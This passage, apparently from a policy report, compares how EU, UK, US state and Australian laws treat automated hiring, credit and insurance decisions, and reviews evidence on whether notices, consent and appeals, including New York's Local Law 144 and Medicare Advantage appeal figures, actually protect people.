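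### One rejected job application under each law

In an invented example set in January 2027, an employer receives 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. Its software scores them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the other 380 with one click. Leila, a qualified applicant, is ranked 150th because the software misread the expiry date on her forklift licence, and she receives a rejection email that thanks her for her interest.

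If the job is in Germany, Article 22 applies, because one click is not meaningful review. The employer would probably argue that it needed the software to choose whom to hire. EU regulators' guidelines accept this argument when there are tens of thousands of applications, but here there were 400, which a recruiter could read in a week or two. Leila can ask for her data and an explanation, have the date corrected and contest the rejection. But she first has to suspect that software was involved, because the email need not mention it. The AI Act would require the employer to tell her, but not until December.

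In Britain, the employer doesn't have to show that the software was necessary. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her ask for a human to review it. If the employer wrongly believes that the recruiter's click counts as human involvement, she will get the same bare email as in Germany.

A large employer in California must give Leila notice before it uses the software, because the recruiter fails the three-part test. She probably can't opt out, because the tool assesses her ability to do the job. The employer might lose that exception if its tool misreads licences so often that it doesn't work for its purpose, but she would struggle to prove this from one case. She can request an explanation and ask the employer to correct her data, though the rules don't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the rejection.

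Colorado's Act helps a job applicant most at the start. Within 30 days she learns that software ranked her and gets instructions for finding out which data it used and correcting it. A person will then reconsider her application if the employer finds that commercially reasonable. If the employer refuses, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the Act.

In Australia, the only new protection is a paragraph in the employer's privacy policy.

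Now suppose the recruiter opens Leila's application, sees the score, spends three minutes on the file and agrees with the software without checking the licence. The error and the result are the same, but the employer can plausibly say that a human decided, so Article 22, the British safeguards and the California rules may no longer apply. Colorado's duties still apply because the score influenced the decision. Australia's disclosure requirement also still applies, and the AI Act's notice and explanation requirements will apply from December 2027.

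Finally, suppose Leila never saw the job because software showed the advertisement mainly to men. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both exclude advertising, so she would have to rely on discrimination law. The AI Act treats targeting job advertisements as high-risk, but Leila never applied, so she would have no rejection to ask about.

### Cost, delay and protection

Business groups argue that the costs of these laws outweigh the protection they provide. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the Digital Omnibus has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Differences between the laws also add expense for companies that operate in several countries, because the same hiring tool needs a legal justification in Germany, an opt-out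 analysis in California and a 30-day notice in Colorado.

Some of that expense is avoidable without weakening anyone's rights. Colorado lets lenders combine its notice with the one federal credit law already requires, as long as the combined notice meets both sets of requirements. It also keeps costs down by requiring information in stages. The employer publishes one general notice, writes only to people with an adverse outcome, and gathers the details only for those who ask. The cost of human review is harder to reduce because the review's value comes from the time a person spends on the file.

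Civil-society groups reply that simplification can remove protection as well as paperwork. EDRi advises rejecting most of the GDPR changes outright, even where the Council had improved on the Commission's text. Its position on Article 22 is easy to defend, because the Commission's rewrite gives nothing to people refused by software. It is less persuasive as a defence of the present law, which gives employers an incentive to add a clerk to the process because doing so can let them avoid explaining their software.

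Delay divides the two sides in the same way. The Council of the EU presents the later dates for high-risk AI as a source of legal certainty, and companies do need to know which technical standards they have to meet before they redesign a product. But applicants must wait another 16 months for the AI Act's notice, oversight and explanation. Delay also penalises companies that prepare on time. Employers that paid for impact assessments to comply with Colorado's 2024 law were preparing for duties that never took effect. Those that waited saved the money, so both groups have a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

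## Evidence on whether notice, consent and appeal protect people

Most of these laws rely on people to challenge the software's refusals themselves. A person has to receive a notice, understand it, suspect a mistake, appeal, reach a reviewer who can change the result, and win. The shares of people who complete each step multiply, as in the earlier formula for appeals. If half of those who reached each of the six steps completed it, fewer than 2% would get their decision corrected. Researchers have measured several of these steps, but in different fields and usually without separating automated decisions from human ones.

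### New York's law on hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is a test of what employers do when they have to tell applicants about software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must obtain a yearly bias audit and tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use an automated tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must let candidates request a different selection process. Candidates who write to the employer can find out within 30 days the type and source of the data the tool uses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

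Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30% therefore has to comply, but one that splits the weight equally between the score and a single interview does not. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the employer had to notify them.

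For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed after receiving one. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and employers of lower-paid staff may behave differently.

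The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the rules. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, but publishing a large gap between groups could help someone sue for discrimination. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The same auditors thought that many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths test, yet only nine of the 386 comparisons in published audits failed it. Employers with good results may be more willing to publish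 them.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published by employers, software suppliers and auditors. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all of that software scores people, so many of the companies without audits may not have needed one. The researchers also had no central collection to search, and some employers posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

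Many of the audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that counting these applicants could often turn a pass on the four-fifths test into a failure. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 90% of the men's. Another 40 women leave the question about sex blank, and the tool selects five of them. The true rate for women is then 50 in 140, or 36%, which is 71% of the men's rate.

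Enforcement depended on complaints. Applicants can report an employer through the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* or by calling 311. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department. The auditors also found that staff had reviewed 32 companies without using the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, and had missed most of the possible violations.

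The department received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post. Even if that number is right, it isn't evidence that employers comply, because applicants who get no notice usually don't know they were owed one.

The department has accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. But more inspectors would not fix the law's definition, which still lets an employer escape the law by giving the score slightly less weight.

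### Reading a notice and suspecting a mistake

People often ignore the notices they receive. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join what looked like a new social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% of the students missed terms that let the company share their data with employers and an intelligence agency and that demanded their first-born child as payment. Someone applying for a benefit has more at stake and may read more carefully. Even so, Wright and colleagues cite research showing that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read all the privacy information companies give them.

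The students in the New York search had trouble finding notices and audits even though they knew what to look for. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits, and some of the supposed notices were statements that the company did not use automated tools. Only three real notices mentioned the types of data involved, and none of the audit reports contained enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

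People need information about their own case to suspect a mistake. Leila, the invented applicant whose forklift licence the software misread, would learn from a New York notice that a tool was going to assess her qualifications, but she would have no reason to think of the expiry date. If her rejection letter listed the date the software had used, she could spot the error in seconds. General notice before a decision can help people decide whether to apply, but it's a poor way to reveal individual errors.

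Sometimes a person has nothing to examine, as when software never shows them a job advertisement. Katyal describes how journalists revealed in 2016 that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of them. Facebook first defended the categories, then three months later removed them for housing, credit and job advertisements. The users who never saw the advertisements could hardly have prompted this change themselves.

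### How many people appeal, and how many win

American health insurance offers unusually complete figures on appeals, although insurers don't report which refusals came from software. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the public Medicare programme, and gives some figures for the public programme.

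| | Marketplace plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Public Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Payment after treatment | Approval before treatment | Approval before treatment |
| Number of refusals | 85 million | 4.1 million | 72,000 |
| Share of requests refused | 19% | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Share of refusals appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 34% | 80.7% | 28.7% |

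Some people have good reason not to appeal. Marketplace insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25% of their refusals, and medical necessity for only 5%. Nobody gains by contesting the refusal of a duplicate bill. A clinic can also file a new claim instead of appealing, and the old one still counts as a refusal in the statistics even if the insurer pays the new one.

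Many people don't know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Among marketplace customers, only 34% knew of the right. Of people who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

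An appeal usually goes first to the insurer that refused the claim. People who lose can take some kinds of case to an independent outside reviewer, but only about 4% of them did so in 2024. That was around 5,900 cases, or roughly one for every 14,000 of the year's 85 million refusals.

Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often, probably because the refusal comes before the treatment and their doctors want to go ahead. The share of refusals they appeal has grown since 2019, when it was 7.5%. It varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

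### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

The 80.7% covers only the Medicare Advantage refusals that were appealed, so it does not show that four in five of all refusals are mistakes. Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 lead to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals succeed. Nobody re-examines the other 885. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 885 were correct, to 98%, if all were mistaken.

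Two insurers can have the same success rate on appeal but very different error rates. Suppose one wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 patients and another wrongly refuses 500 of 1,000. At each insurer, 40 of the wrongly refused patients appeal, along with ten who were correctly refused, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Both insurers report 50 appeals and an 80% success rate. The second makes five times as many errors, but its wrongly refused patients are less likely to appeal.

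An appeal may succeed because the first decision was poor or because, as KFF notes, the original request lacked a document that the insurer needed. Success rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and a high rate could have either cause.

Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of all refusals, which inspectors from the federal health department did for one week in June 2019. According to Advisory Board (2022), they drew 250 refusals of approval and 250 refusals of payment from the 15 largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that 13% of the refused approvals and 18% of the refused payments met Medicare's rules, so the insurers should have granted them. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the count behind the 13% as 33 of 247, which puts the true rate for approvals that week between about 9% and 18%.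 In the same year, more than 80% of appeals succeeded.

Insurers reversed about 3% of the sampled refusals of approval, through appeals or other corrections. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, roughly three-quarters of the mistaken refusals remained in force.

Missing paperwork explains only part of this. The report from the HHS Office of Inspector General describes requests that insurers refused for lack of documents even though the patient's existing medical records were sufficient. In other cases, insurers applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules. Neither the report nor the appeal statistics show whether software made these mistakes more often than people did.

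AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the report gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. Combined with the 13% figure, this implies that insurers wrongly refused about seven requests in every 1,000, which is a fair measure of how often this happens to patients who request treatment. A patient who has already been refused needs the 13% figure to judge whether the refusal might be wrong, and the 80% figure to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

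### Explanations, disclosure and the sense of fairness

People may value an explanation even when it changes nothing. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018), in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, described automated decisions, such as a refused loan, to participants and varied the style of explanation. The style affected how just the decision seemed mainly when participants saw several styles. A real applicant normally gets one letter, so they have no other explanation to compare it with.

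In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about an invented loan decision. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. This gives some support to laws that offer an appeal instead of routine human approval, though none of the participants had a real loan at stake.

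Perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether a system treats people well. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups. A lender that surveys only its approved customers is therefore likely to hear that its software is fair, even if the software treated the applicants it refused unfairly.

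Disclosure can greatly change what people do when they can easily walk away. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the effect may be smaller now. The result still explains why a company might prefer to put the disclosure where few people will see it.

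Other studies have found that people often trust AI at least as much as they trust humans. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) asked 958 Dutch adults to evaluate decisions in media, health and justice. Participants often rated AI decisions at least as highly as those by human experts. Most applicants who had a choice in the Philippine hiring trial also picked the AI interviewer, but they were choosing only who would interview them, not who would make the hiring decision.

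### What people know and want

The public has heard little about some of the most consequential systems. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, and about two-thirds chose procedures for appealing against decisions. Respondents could choose several measures without giving anything up, so their answers don't show which measures they would sacrifice for a faster decision.

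Americans expressed more hostility to AI in hiring than applicants in the Philippine trial showed in their choices. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in December 2022, 66% said they would not want to apply for a job with an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision, and 61% had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Opinions may have changed since, because far more people now use AI. The survey question also partly explains the difference from the trial, since Pew asked about an imagined employer, while the Filipino applicants wanted a particular job.

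More recent American polls show strong feelings about health insurers' refusals but don't distinguish automated decisions from human ones. In a January 2026 KFF poll, 66% of insured adults called delays and denials by insurers a "major problem", and 33% said that in the past two years an insurer had refused them a service or drug their doctor had prescribed. A year earlier, 55% of US adults thought closer regulation of insurers' decisions should be a "top priority". Few patients could say which of those decisions were automated, because insurers don't tell them.

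### Consent when refusing costs the job

Job applicants who object to software can lose the job, a risk that survey respondents don't face. The New York notice informs candidates that they can request an alternative, which DLA Piper describes as a right to "opt out". But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Applicants without that legal protection can be sure of avoiding the software only by not applying.

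Consent under these conditions means little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an applicant thinks she has a 10% chance of getting the job if software reads her application and a 15% chance if a person does. Suppose also that one employer in four grants requests for a human reader and the rest drop the application. Asking for a human then gives her about a 4% chance, so she accepts the software although she believes it is worse for her, and the employer records her consent. Asking would improve her chances only if more than two employers in three granted the request.

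Delay has the same effect on benefit claimants. If a human decision takes six weeks longer, someone with rent due on Friday and no savings can't afford to wait for it. The claimants who opt out will then be disproportionately those who need the money least, and an office might wrongly conclude that poorer claimants are content with the software.

Even when people can refuse without penalty, consent depends heavily on how the request is presented. Christine Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different cookie notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Preselected options and the layout of the choices greatly affected how many visitors accepted. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites followed the GDPR's rules on defaults and specific purposes. If an employer reports 95% consent to its hiring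 software, that rate may mainly reflect the design of the consent form.

The Philippine trial came closer to a fair test, because one group of applicants could choose a human interviewer without giving up their application. The 5% who hung up on the AI interviewer are only the people who objected most strongly. The other 95% may include many who would have preferred a person but wanted the job more. To measure consent properly, a deployer would have to offer a human route and an automated one with equal speed and chance of success.

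### The case against notice, and its other readers

Critics of notice can argue that it is harmful as well as wasteful. Wright and colleagues cite research finding that statements about equal opportunity and diversity reduced applications from minority job seekers. Such statements can also persuade minority applicants to reveal information that a prejudiced employer uses against them. A notice that describes a tool as fair and audited might mislead people in a similar way if the audit is as incomplete as many in New York.

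Notice can change the behaviour that a system is trying to measure. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. An employer looking for a sympathetic care worker could therefore reject good candidates who had hidden that quality. The problem is worse in fraud detection, where an agency that publishes its exact rules teaches people how to avoid them.

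The risk that people will game the system is a reason to limit what a notice contains, but a weak reason to send no notice. An agency can keep its fraud threshold secret and still tell a claimant which employer, dates and earnings it used. Honest claimants need those facts to find errors, and disclosing them does little to help dishonest claimants, who already know whether the facts are true.

Sending such letters also costs little once the software can fill them in. The main expense is answering the replies. If specific letters raise the share of people who write back from 3% to 10%, an office that refuses 10,000 claims and spends 30 minutes on each reply will need 500 hours instead of 150. Part of the extra 350 hours will go to dealing with mistakes whose consequences the claimants would otherwise have borne.

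A stronger objection is that notice leaves individuals to police the organisations that make decisions about them. The people with the most to lose may have the least time to do this, and correcting one person's decision does not change the system that produced it.

However, lawyers, advisers and auditors also read notices, and they can spot patterns that individual recipients miss. Lawyers who handled several appeals in Michigan noticed a pattern in MiDAS's decisions that no single claimant could have seen. Suppose 10,000 people receive a refusal that lists the data used, and all but ten throw it away. If those ten take theirs to the same advice centre, an adviser may notice that the software misread the same kind of document each time. In New York, the comptroller's auditors found the possible violations by reading posted audits that few job seekers had probably opened.

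Drivers have used individual rights to information for the same purpose. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked for their personal data and an explanation of how the platforms' systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The drivers needed this material to build their claims because the companies held nearly all the evidence.

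The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus could restrict that use by giving employers more room to refuse a request on the grounds that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute rather than data protection. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four cases that had led to successful claims or action by regulators, and concluded that similar results would become harder to achieve. The institute represents one side of the argument, and its study shows how employers could argue without establishing whether judges would agree. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Turki also reports that the Commission made no full impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of what workers would lose.

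If notice is partly for lawyers, journalists and researchers, a page on each employer's website is a bad place for it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one central place, using a standard format and keeping old versions. A regulator could then compare employers without first finding each audit, and an applicant would have one place to look.

Deployers can still leave information out of public documents. Katyal therefore proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees can see the data and rules that trade secrecy hides from everyone else. An employee who knows that the software misreads licences can report it even if no rejected applicant suspects a fault.
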